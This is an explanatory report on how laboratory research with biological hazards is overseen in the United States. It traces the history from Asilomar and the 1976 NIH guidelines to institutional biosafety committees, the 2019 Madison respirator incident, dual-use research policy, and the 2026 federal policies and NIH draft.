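# Overseeing emerging technologies in laboratories and projects: where current frameworks fall short and what alternatives have been tried or proposed

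## How oversight reaches the laboratory

Oversight of an emerging technology means any arrangement in which someone other than the people doing the work checks it and can influence, change or stop it. Legislatures and ministries write many of the rules but rarely see the work. A researcher fills in a form, a committee at her institution reads it, a safety officer inspects the room, a funder decides whether to pay, and in some fields an outside evaluator tests the result. The rules take effect through these people and can fail at any of these steps.

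Much of the experience with laboratory oversight comes from biology in the United States. The country has no single federal law on biosafety (protection against accidents with biological agents) and biosecurity (protection against their theft or deliberate misuse), according to a Congressional Research Service study that Legis1 reported on in July 2026. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, only registered and inspected laboratories may hold certain listed pathogens and toxins. Outside this program, oversight is a mixture of guidance, grant conditions, and self-governance, meaning oversight by the scientific community or the organisation doing the work.

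### One experiment from idea to publication

A virologist at an American university might plan to remove pieces of a bird virus's genes, one at a time, to find out what each piece does. She would expect the changes to weaken the virus, but one of them could let it infect more kinds of animals.

A virologist is the first to check her own research plan. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, she must decide before applying for federal money whether her project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to her answer in writing. A project counts if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and a changed host range, and is also capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not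 fund such work. If one of the outcomes is merely possible, the project is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after an independent review.

Suppose a researcher declares that her project may need special oversight. A review entity at her university, with at least five members who know the life sciences and have no stake in the project, then assesses the risks and benefits with her. A designated university official certifies the application. The university's biosafety committee, an older body that reviews work with biological hazards under National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules, checks the containment. The biosafety officer trains the staff, inspects the laboratory and takes reports of spills. If the project involved human volunteers, an ethics board would review that part.

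The funding agency reads the researcher's attestation and looks for anything she and the university missed. If it wants to fund the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and sends both to a single national review body, which has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. Once the project is funded, the university's review entity checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work begins to look like the prohibited kind, she must halt it immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report it, she can lose eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years.

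If the researcher instead attests that the definition does not apply, the agency still reads the form. The national body may audit up to 25% of such negative attestations each year, but it is not required to audit any. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the first judgement, which is made by the researcher, who knows the experiment best and has the most to lose from a delay. This process may not be operating yet, because agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. A suspension of federally funded work of this kind, ordered in May 2025, continues until the guidance and the review bodies exist.

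If the virologist orders synthetic DNA, the supplier can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and ask who the customer is. The government first recommended such screening in 2010 as a voluntary practice. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, describes a framework under which researchers with federal life-science grants would have to buy from providers that met its requirements. The executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left future screening policy uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the White House had finished the revision.

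Journal editors review the work last, when the virus already exists and only the information can still be controlled. The July policy merely suggests that editors could consider reviewing such manuscripts more strictly.

Most of these checks depend on federal funding. A company that pays for its own virology and has no federal grants would face few of them. The U.S. government "strongly" encourages such institutions to set up equivalent procedures and warns that failing to do so may count against them in later applications, but it concedes that stopping all such research would take new legislation. The select agent regulator's authority depends instead on the pathogen, regardless of who pays for the work.

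### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

This reliance on grants and committees goes back to a dispute over recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and that Robert Pollack, an instructor there, telephoned Berg to object. The worry was that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is used in laboratories everywhere and also lives in the human gut. Berg did not go ahead. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists published a call for a voluntary pause in certain experiments, and scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant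 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out their conclusions, which rest on matching containment to estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four levels, from minimal to high risk, and postponed a further group, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Since nobody could measure the risks, protection was to be strict at first and to loosen as evidence came in. Four or five people, including James Watson, voted against the statement. The next day a new NIH advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

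The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and set detailed requirements. A researcher who wanted to clone random fragments of bird DNA, for instance, needed a laboratory held at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, and a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which about one cell in 100 million could be expected to survive outside. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) also describes how responsibilities were divided. The lead investigator carried the primary responsibility and had to estimate the hazard in the grant application. A "biohazard committee" at the institution examined and certified the facilities. NIH study sections, the panels of scientists who assess grant applications, judged the hazard.

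The local committee, which later became the standard model, at first inspected rooms and equipment. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written while he was NIH director, recalls that American scientists did not want local committees second-guessing their protocols and were more comfortable with decisions by their peers at NIH. But central control was slow, and scientists were particularly annoyed that they needed NIH's prior approval for every change to a project. Discretion began to move to the institutions only with the revised guidelines of January 1979.

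They were more consistent in their dislike of legislation. At Asilomar the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned of recommendations "crystallizing into legislation", and an evening of lawyers' talks about negligence, strict liability and the possible authority of the secretary of labor made the participants more determined to settle the matter themselves. Berg (2004) acknowledges in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that they were motivated by a stake in seeing the science proceed and in not leaving others to set the rules. Members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties. Scientific organisations lobbied hard, and none of the bills became law. NIH could manage without a law because it paid for the vast majority of the work and could withhold the money.

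Another argument, this one of principle, was that guidelines can change as fast as the science does. The first years only partly support this. The 1976 text needed revision within six months, but it included no procedure for revision and stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while NIH, despite having avoided legislation, went through hearings, lawsuits and an environmental impact statement.

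Berg considers the outcome a success because hundreds of millions of experiments have produced no documented hazard to public health. That record is good evidence that the feared dangers were small, but much weaker evidence that the oversight would have caught them, since it was never tested against them. In an open letter to the conference, the group Science for the People denied that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The historian Luis Campos, in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, finds that people still remember Asilomar in three competing ways, as a model of responsible self-governance, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist, exclusionary gathering.

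In 1975 very few people could do this kind of work, the scientist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025). The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide. Berg himself doubted that the method would work for disputes about commercial interests or deeply held values, where the parties have little reason to compromise.

### The Collingridge dilemma

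The Asilomar scientists were making rules for a technology whose effects nobody knew. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave this problem its usual name, the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

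*Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) recounts an example from European mobile telephony. In 1987 the designers of the GSM standard chose a method that lets several callers share one frequency. Two years later, after operators and governments from 13 countries had signed up to the standard, it emerged that phones using this method made certain hearing aids buzz from up to 40 metres away, painfully in some models.

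The scientists at Asilomar responded to the dilemma by starting with strict controls, to be relaxed later. But early restrictions can also block the research that would reveal a technology's effects, a problem the simple statement of the dilemma leaves out. Fredrickson observed that the experiments the scientists banned as potentially hazardous were the ones that would eventually have to supply the answers. In 1977 opponents sued to stop a government study designed to measure the risks of recombinant DNA, but in March 1978 the judge refused to block it.

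Collingridge argued for decisions that people can reverse or correct cheaply, not for better forecasts. He also studied what makes mature technologies hard to change, such as long lead times, large scale and competition. Later writers have often passed over this part of his work. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that work on responsible innovation cites the dilemma far more than it engages with his thinking.

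### Adaptive and distributed oversight

Adaptive oversight is one way of acting on Collingridge's advice. Rule-makers plan from the start to revise the rules as evidence comes in about the technology and the rules themselves. For example, a town council might lower the speed limit on one street for a year, count the accidents, and set a date in advance for deciding whether to keep the limit. Changing a rule after a scandal is not adaptive oversight, because nobody planned for the change or gathered evidence for it.

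In distributed oversight, several independent bodies share the task of checking, and no single gatekeeper decides. When someone buys a house, for example, the bank sends a valuer, the buyer hires a surveyor, a lawyer searches the title and an insurer assesses the flood risk. Any of them can hold up the sale, and each may notice what the others missed. But each may also assume that another has looked, so having many checkers is of little use if nobody knows which of them is responsible for what. In a 2015 interview published by Lab Manager, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman described US oversight of risky biology as "piecemeal, ad hoc, and uncoordinated".

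The two ideas are independent, since a single agency can revise its rules every year and a dozen bodies can keep applying rules that none of them reconsiders.

Either kind can use many instruments. Gunashekar and colleagues, at the research institute RAND Europe, compared ten historical and then-current cases for the research funder Wellcome. Some rested on binding law. The Cartagena Protocol of 2003 governs the movement of genetically modified organisms across borders, and a British act of 1990 created an authority that licenses fertility clinics. A looser example is the "sandbox", an idea the UK's financial regulator developed in 2015, which lets firms run limited trials of new products while exempt from some of the regulator's requirements. The NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA fall in between, because they are written as advice but breaking them can lead to the loss of grants.

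The RAND team drew eight lessons, among them that oversight should be anticipatory, adaptable and open to the public, and warned that these can conflict because consulting widely takes time when quick action is needed. The lessons are too general to determine how an oversight system should be designed, and the team picked its ten cases together with Wellcome, so they are illustrations rather than a representative sample. The failed cases are more instructive. Danish doctors set up a database of patient records with two functions, and over about a decade it gained seven more while its legal basis stayed the same. It closed after an official investigation in 2014 found that its comprehensive use had no legal basis.

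### Five questions

Such different arrangements are hard to compare by name or legal form. Five questions make comparison possible, and they apply equally well to a university committee, an airline reporting scheme or an AI company.

The 1976 guidelines made oversight depend on whether an experiment used a particular technique, the joining of DNA segments outside a cell. Researchers could easily tell whether they were using it, but the rule also covered a lot of harmless work. The 2026 policy makes oversight depend on an experiment's outcome, which is closer to the actual danger but requires someone to predict the result before the experiment is done.

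Oversight can happen before a project is funded, before the work starts, while it is going on, at publication or after an accident. Early reviewers can change more of a project but know less about it, which is a small-scale version of Collingridge's dilemma.

The independence of oversight depends on who reviews the research and who pays the reviewers. A colleague understands the work but may later need a favour from the researcher. Funders have conflicts of interest too. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who worked with Relman, pointed out that NIH tries both to promote research and to stop dangerous research, and that these aims sometimes conflict.

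Some oversight bodies can stop a project, while others can only advise. NIH's recombinant DNA committee made recommendations that the director usually accepted but could set aside. This happened in December 1992, when NIH and the Food and Drug Administration allowed an untested gene therapy for a woman dying of brain cancer, despite the committee's misgivings about so quick a review. Even a body with veto power can block work only within its jurisdiction. Around 1980, an American scientist whose gene therapy protocol had met with disapproval at home tried the treatment in Israel and Italy.

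An oversight system can learn from its mistakes only if someone records errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), the record reaches a person who can change the rules, and that person has a procedure for changing them. In 1976 NIH had no such procedure. The 2026 policy requires funding agencies to report each year on the projects that the national body reviewed and to include any changes they recommend to the process, but it makes no one in particular responsible for acting on those recommendations.

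## Biosafety committees in US research institutions

Biosafety committees decide whether an experiment may begin, whereas their predecessors, the "biohazard committees" of 1976, certified rooms and equipment. They apply the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a much-revised version of the 1976 guidelines. Caruso, Myatt and Bierer explain in *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (2020) that an institution that receives any federal funding for such research must follow the guidelines for all of it, including projects funded from other sources. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines with a policy that would cover many more kinds of work.

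The guidelines still cover only genetic engineering, as they did in 1976. They may apply to a laboratory that puts a foreign gene into a harmless bacterium, but not to one that grows a lethal, unmodified bacterium. Many institutions have narrowed this gap themselves by having their committees also review work with natural pathogens.

### From registration form to vote

A committee has at least five members. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community. The rest are mostly the institution's own staff, such as virologists, animal specialists and the biosafety officer.

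The researcher starts by registering her project. She names the organism, the source of any genes she plans to insert, and the procedures she will use, and she proposes a containment level. She and the committee choose the level with the help of two scales that use the same numbers. Risk groups classify the agent by how much harm it does to a healthy adult, and biosafety levels describe the laboratory and how people work in it.

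| | Risk group (the agent) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand-washing, basic protective clothing |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious and often treatable, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may throw droplets into the air |
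| 3 | Serious or lethal disease for which treatments or vaccines may exist, such as tuberculosis | Controlled entry, air that flows inward, and cabinets for all open work with the agent |
| 4 | Serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment, such as Ebola | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated zone |

The biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH. The manual offers best practices and has no regulatory force of its own (Batalis 2024, *Anticipating Biological Risk*). An agent's risk group and biosafety level often match, but a committee may allow a lower level for a weakened strain of a risk group 3 virus or require a higher one for a procedure that creates an aerosol.

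NIH (2026) illustrates the committee's reasoning in a draft template for minutes. In one sample entry, a researcher wants to inject mice with a disabled virus carrying the gene for part of the tetanus toxin. The gene works only in cells that contain a particular enzyme, so it should stay inactive in a staff member who is accidentally exposed. In another entry, containment is at level 2 for the injection and the next 72 hours, with extra care over needles and animal handling, then drops to level 1 for housing the animals.

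The committee can approve the project, approve it with conditions, or defer it until the researcher supplies more information. If it sets conditions, someone has to verify that they have been met. For example, the biosafety officer might check that the safety cabinets have current certificates before work starts. After approval, the researcher must bring any change that could affect the risk back to the committee. The officer inspects the laboratory, and the committee reviews accidents and inspection results.

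A committee can block work, at least before it starts. Members may not vote on projects they take part in or have a financial interest in, but most of the remaining members work for the same institution as the researcher, which also pays the biosafety officer.

### Missing minutes and small teams

Outsiders can judge a committee mainly by its minutes, which the guidelines have long required institutions to release on request. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, requested minutes to test whether institutions complied. It examined the responses of 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies and judged that fewer than 5% provided adequate public access, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

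Edward Hammond, who ran the project, also evaluated 218 college and university committees on their replies. At the time, the government was giving the committees a role in reviewing dual-use research, which is legitimate research that could also be used to cause harm. Hammond called a wider mandate "unsound, and potentially dangerous" in a news article reproduced in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). NIH and the committees responded that many universities had simply misunderstood broadly written guidelines.

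That defence is plausible, but it means committees had worked for decades under rules they did not understand. The survey measured how open committees were, not how carefully they reviewed projects. A committee may have reviewed every project with care even if it refused to hand over its minutes, or kept tidy minutes while approving everything after very brief discussion.

NIH responded by explaining the rules again. Amy Patterson, who directed the responsible office, sent committees a memorandum in May 2004, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, and a second in February 2007, *Guidance on the Content of Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*. Between the two memoranda, the Sunshine Project (2006) ran another survey, gave institutions about six weeks to reply, and said it would file a formal complaint against any committee that did not reply.

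Hammond and Margaret Race of the SETI Institute published a broader evaluation in 2008. A Stanford talk on the same subject, CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, drew on four to five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions and reported "serious ongoing problems". In written testimony in October 2007, the Sunshine Project told Congress that no comprehensive official source listed the country's high-containment laboratories, and that government agencies had asked the group for its data.

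Only for meetings held since June 2025 has NIH required institutions to post their minutes online, 21 years after Patterson's first memorandum.

Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed members of ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association, and the committee contacts on NIH's list. They sent the survey to 1,096 people, and 541 answered at least part of it. They excluded 21 who worked abroad, leaving 520 respondents.

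Of the 392 respondents who reported how many biosafety or biosecurity practitioners their institution had, 168 (43%) reported two or fewer, including 19 who reported none. Among the 295 who described how they divided their work, about 70% spent roughly three-quarters or more of their time on biosafety, and only 17 people spent that much on biosecurity.

When Gillum and colleagues asked whether the workplace did research covered by the federal dual-use policy of the time, 50 of the 407 who answered, or about one in eight, chose "I do not know". The proportion was about the same for research that might produce enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, at 44 of 361. The respondents were people who oversee such work or are their institution's named contact for it.

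Oversight seems to receive better financial support when the law requires it. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), academic respondents rated financial support at 2.87 for select agent oversight, which is legally required, 2.13 for dual-use oversight, and 1.83 for oversight of enhanced pathogens.

Teams of five or more also rated their institutions' channels for reporting rule-breaking higher (3.99 out of 5) than lone practitioners did (3.32). This does not establish that hiring more staff improves oversight, because institutions with more dangerous research probably hire more people to oversee it, and the respondents were rating their own systems.

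The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents could skip questions, and 225 of the 520 did not answer the one about their time. The team counted people rather than institutions, so several answers may describe the same university. A few of the printed figures are also inconsistent. For example, the paper gives "10 out of 50" as 20% in one place and 65.71% in another. The results give a reasonable idea of how thinly many institutions staff this work, but they are a poor basis for detailed comparisons between types of institution.

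### A loose hose in Madison

On 9 December 2019, two experienced researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison were taking nasal samples from ferrets while a trainee watched. The ferrets were part of an experiment on how H5N1 avian influenza spreads, and had spent about a day in contact with infected ferrets, some carrying a laboratory-made strain and others an unmodified one. Each researcher wore a powered respirator, in which a blower pushes filtered air through a hose into a hood.

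Between two rounds of sampling, the trainee's hose came off its blower. The trainee and another team member noticed, and the team reconnected it within seconds. The ferrets were already back in filtered cages, and the researchers had disinfected the cabinet and their protective clothing, according to the incident report that UW–Madison (2023) later posted online.

The laboratory reacted quickly. One of the researchers radioed the operations manager, who called the university's "responsible official", who answers for its select agents. The trainee began the laboratory's quarantine procedure. The responsible official notified the Federal Select Agent Program and the biosafety officer, and consulted doctors before releasing the trainee. According to Ackerman (2023), in *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety*, the official also immediately informed the chair of the biosafety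 committee. Within days the laboratory's head, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, told his programme officer at the NIH institute that funded the work about the incident.

But nobody reported the incident to NIH's Office of Science Policy, which administers the guidelines. The guidelines require an immediate report of any accident in a level 3 laboratory that leads to an "overt or potential exposure". The responsible official and the biosafety officer decided that there had been no exposure of either kind, and the doctors agreed. The two officials reasoned that the ferrets were in containment and not yet shedding virus, that decontamination had come first, and that the trainee would have been breathing filtered air left in the hood.

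NIH disagreed about the need to report the incident. UW–Madison's *Dec. 9, 2019* describes discussions with the agency's science policy office that ended in late January with a recommendation to report. The full committee heard about the incident at its meeting on 5 February, 58 days after it happened. The university submitted the report on 10 February, and NIH replied on 27 March that the university's actions "appear appropriate".

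According to the report, the cause is uncertain, but the hose may not have been fully locked into place and may have worked loose. The laboratory reviewed its training and procedures, reminded researchers to check their connections, and emphasized these checks more in its annual refresher course.

The incident became a public dispute in April 2023, when the journalist Alison Young described it in USA Today. UW–Madison's *Dangerous lab leaks happen far more often than the public is aware* excerpts a separate article in which critics charged that the university had never told the public or state and local health officials. The box for state or local public health on the report form is indeed blank. A letter from members of Congress, posted on Senator Ron Johnson's website, described the hose failure as "potentially exposing" the trainee. The university maintained in its *Response to GOP congressional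 inquiry* that there had been no exposure, potential or otherwise. Ackerman also objected to Young describing the weeks of meetings with NIH as a delay.

On the evidence in the report, the danger was probably very small, and the university told several federal bodies more than it had to. The weakness is that two university employees decided, by interpreting the word "potential", whether the NIH office responsible for the guidelines would receive a report. The committee, which is supposed to consider whether an accident calls for new precautions, met to discuss the matter only after NIH had asked for a report.

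### The case for keeping review local

Moving such decisions to Washington could slow them down, as central control did in the 1970s. A local committee can meet every month, and its members know things that are hard to put in an application, such as whether an old ventilation system is reliable or whether a laboratory has just lost its most experienced technician.

Local review becomes wasteful when a project spans several institutions, because each institution's committee must review the same experiment. Caruso and colleagues, who work at Harvard and its affiliated hospitals, noted that some cancer trials in Boston went through one ethics review and then three or more biosafety reviews. They knew of no published evidence that the repeated reviews made anyone safer.

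Sixteen legally independent institutions in Boston and Cambridge, with five biosafety committees between them, made a reliance agreement that lets one committee review a project for another. The agreement's leaders met every two weeks for two years to work out the terms. A researcher who wants a single review submits a request before her application, and each committee decides for each project whether to hand over the review or do its own. The reviewing committee assesses the application and handles approvals and suspensions. The other institution still trains its own staff, inspects its own rooms and provides medical care.

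Suppose a scientist at a hospital without a level 3 laboratory wants to use one at a neighbouring university. Under the agreement, the university's committee, which knows the laboratory, can review the experiment for both institutions. The hospital's own committee, which has little experience of such work, no longer has to duplicate the review.

Caruso and colleagues report less duplication and more trust between committees, but they helped design the scheme and give no figures for the time saved. Researchers used it less than expected in the first year. Most laboratory projects were amendments to existing approvals, and clinical trials often added sites months after the first review.

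The agreement also cannot easily extend beyond one metropolitan area, because NIH requires two members who represent the surrounding community, and institutions have taken this to mean people who live there. Caruso and colleagues suggested letting outside members represent communities more generally, or adding a local resident by video for each review. Either change would make sharing easier, but the first would lose some of the local knowledge that justifies having these committees.

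Cities can add their own oversight. Boston and Cambridge require permits for recombinant DNA work regardless of who funds it, so their rules also cover companies that are not bound by NIH's grant conditions. Permit holders must allow inspections and report all incidents to the city.

### The draft policy of August 2026

NIH's proposed replacement for the guidelines would keep the committees but change what they review. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend review from genetic engineering to any laboratory research with biohazards that poses a known or potential risk to human health, including work with natural pathogens, toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. Committees would no longer review work with genetically modified plants. The policy would apply to all such biomedical research at any institution that receives NIH money, even if another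 funder pays for the project. It would operate alongside the July 2026 policy on high-risk research.

Institutions currently register their committees with NIH and update the registration every year. Under the draft, a senior representative would instead sign an assurance that the institution complies. NIH would approve the assurance for up to four years and could restrict or withdraw its approval. Covered research would require an approved assurance, so NIH would gain a way to stop all such research at an institution.

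The draft ties the level of review to a project's risk more closely than the current guidelines do. One committee member or a small group could approve lower-risk work, such as experiments with unmodified group 2 agents or well-characterised cell lines, and report the decision to the full committee. The current guidelines do not permit this, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). The full committee would still review modified pathogens and all group 3 and 4 agents. NIH would set the containment level for new or emerging agents that the federal manual does not cover.

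The draft would divide requests to lower containment in the same way. Today NIH must approve all of them. Under the draft, committees could decide requests for group 2 agents themselves, while the first request for any group 3 or 4 agent would go to NIH. NIH would publish its decision, and other committees could then apply it. This would free NIH from routine requests, but committees could more easily repeat a mistaken first decision.

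The draft changes accident reporting to require notice to NIH within 24 hours of any incident at level 3 or 4, specifically including potential releases from equipment failures "even when redundant systems were functioning properly". This is directly relevant to the Wisconsin case, where the university's main argument in 2019 was that the other layers of protection had worked.

| | What happened | Under the draft |
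|---|---|---|
| First notice to NIH's policy office | Discussions over the following weeks | Within 24 hours |
| Full report | 10 February 2020, after 63 days | By 8 January 2020 |
| Review by the committee | 5 February 2020 | Required, with no fixed deadline |
| NIH's reply | 27 March 2020 | "Timely", with no fixed deadline |
| Report on the university's website | April 2023 | Within 30 days of NIH's final reply |

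If the university had reported by 8 January and NIH had again taken 46 days to reply, the report would have been public by late March 2020, about three and a half months after the incident. People could already request such reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but they are unlikely to request a report on an incident they don't know about.

The university would have to use a standard form. The NIH draft (2026) has boxes for equipment failure and protective equipment failure, whereas in 2020 the university ticked "other" and wrote in "equipment failure". The draft also requires a root cause, corrective measures and a timetable for any measures not yet taken, written as far as possible in language a lay reader can follow. The form would name the lead researcher but give only job titles for everyone else, and institutions could redact trade secrets and security details.

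NIH's summary of the rule covers any incident at these levels, so an institution that did not report a loose hose would be taking a considerable risk, even if no virus was nearby. A lawyer could still argue that such an incident is not a "potential release".

More reports will improve safety only if someone studies them. The 2020 form, for example, led to a reminder in one laboratory, although researchers elsewhere use the same kind of respirator. The draft commits NIH to an annual summary of incidents and creates a national centre to analyse accident data. The centre would also take voluntary, confidential reports of near misses.

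Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. NIH had already considered more than 200 comments while writing it, according to the agency's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. Before the draft appeared, ABSA International (2026) supported stronger and more professional committees but urged NIH to check where a new policy would duplicate or contradict existing rules. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, asks whether similar biological risks receive similar oversight wherever the work takes place. The draft cannot ensure similar oversight because it still relies on grant conditions. NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund.

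The existing guidelines remain in force until NIH issues a final policy, which would take effect six months after publication. Staffing may then be the main difficulty. Delegated review would save time on simple projects, but the wider scope and the public reports would add work, including at institutions where one or two people now do all the work. NIH acknowledges that the change will require resources, but in the draft notice it promises guidance material and does not mention new funding.

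## Review of research that could be misused

A biosafety committee mainly considers whether an experiment could infect staff or let a pathogen escape from the building, while dual-use reviewers consider whether someone could use the results, materials or methods to cause harm. Good ventilation and careful staff cannot stop someone from misusing a published method. American policy has increasingly treated the two risks together, since a virus altered to spread more easily could start a pandemic through an accident or an attack.

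### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011 two teams of virologists wrote papers on how to make H5N1 avian influenza, which rarely spreads between people, able to pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose laboratory later had the incident with the loose hose, led the one in Madison. The papers caused an outcry over why anyone had allowed the research and whether publishing it would help someone start a pandemic.

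The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the federal government, reviewed the H5N1 research in 2011 and 2012. Its members worried less after the authors added material on the purpose of the research and on their safety and security measures (Evans, *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, 2016). Meanwhile, H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped their experiments and did not resume them until January 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*, February 2013).

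Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments handle security risks in science, thinks the United States was badly equipped for the case because of how it had controlled knowledge since the 1940s. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 automatically classified knowledge about nuclear weapons, whoever produced it. A 1985 directive from President Reagan made classification the only way to restrict the results of federally funded basic research. Classification can work in a weapons laboratory, where officials know which facts are sensitive and who has seen them, but in an open university department they have much more trouble telling which results are dangerous and whom to keep them from.

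Evans also cites Kathleen Vogel, who studied how intelligence agencies came to judge the H5N1 papers a security risk. She concluded that one analyst with the right training could have visited laboratories for ten days and learned a great deal that was not in the manuscripts.

### From a list of agents to a list of outcomes

The government responded with two policies on "dual-use research of concern", its name for the small part of dual-use research that it considered most open to misuse. The 2012 policy dealt with federal funding of such projects, and the September 2014 policy with the duties of the institutions that carried them out. The latter applied to 15 listed agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to drugs. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, either policy would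 have covered the H5N1 work, but that is a minimal test for rules that followed so soon after the H5N1 controversy.

A list of 15 agents is easy to apply because a safety officer can quickly find out whether anyone on campus works with one of them. But it doesn't cover a scientist who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous. A framework introduced in 2017, usually called P3CO, therefore selected experiments for review by their expected results. Funding agencies had to flag grant applications for experiments that could produce a new pandemic, and could refuse the money or require extra safety measures. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that critics complained officials did this largely in secret and ignored privately funded work.

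In May 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic and a dispute over US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, the Biden administration combined the two approaches. The new rules covered more experiments than the old ones but fewer than a 2023 proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science article reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. They put dual-use research of concern in Category 1 and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in Category 2. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, NIH's version required a committee at the federal health department to approve Category 2 projects, and required institutions to report on those projects twice a year and on Category 1 projects once a year.

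Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than 14 months. In June 2025 NIH said it would end support for such research in countries of concern or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend it everywhere else, according to a notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. Gillum (2025), in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, called the result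 a "biosecurity policy vacuum".

The policy of 20 July 2026 replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy also forbids federal funding for life-science research involving countries or institutions on government lists of concern, and requires agencies to assess oversight in other foreign countries before funding risky work there.

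### A proposal under the 2026 policy

A virologist who wants to remove parts of a bird virus's genes has to judge her project against two thresholds. A "substantial risk" of changing which species the virus can infect could make the project ineligible for federal funding, while the potential for such a change calls for review. The U.S. government does not define "substantial risk", but it defines potential as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

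Suppose a researcher and her colleagues estimate a 5% chance that one of their proposed deletions will let the virus infect more kinds of animals. Most virologists would probably call that chance non-trivial, but two reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether it is substantial, and that judgment determines whether the project is eligible or banned.

The definition of harm is also loose. The policy defines "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with a "substantially negative outcome" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, which is nearly circular. It does give the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Harm can also come from information alone, so the virologist has to consider what a hostile reader might learn from her paper.

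If she declares that her project may qualify, she and her university's review entity must write a risk mitigation plan that changes the experiment so that it cannot become the prohibited kind. For example, she might switch to a strain that cannot multiply in mammalian cells. A plan that only moves the dangerous version to a better laboratory is not allowed.

The national review body then takes over. Its members are officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and it must name them and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It usually has up to 90 days to complete a review, or 30 if an agency requests a faster one because of a declared emergency or a critical national security need. The body makes recommendations but cannot stop a project itself. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which partly addresses the old complaint about secrecy,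 although it can leave out sensitive details.

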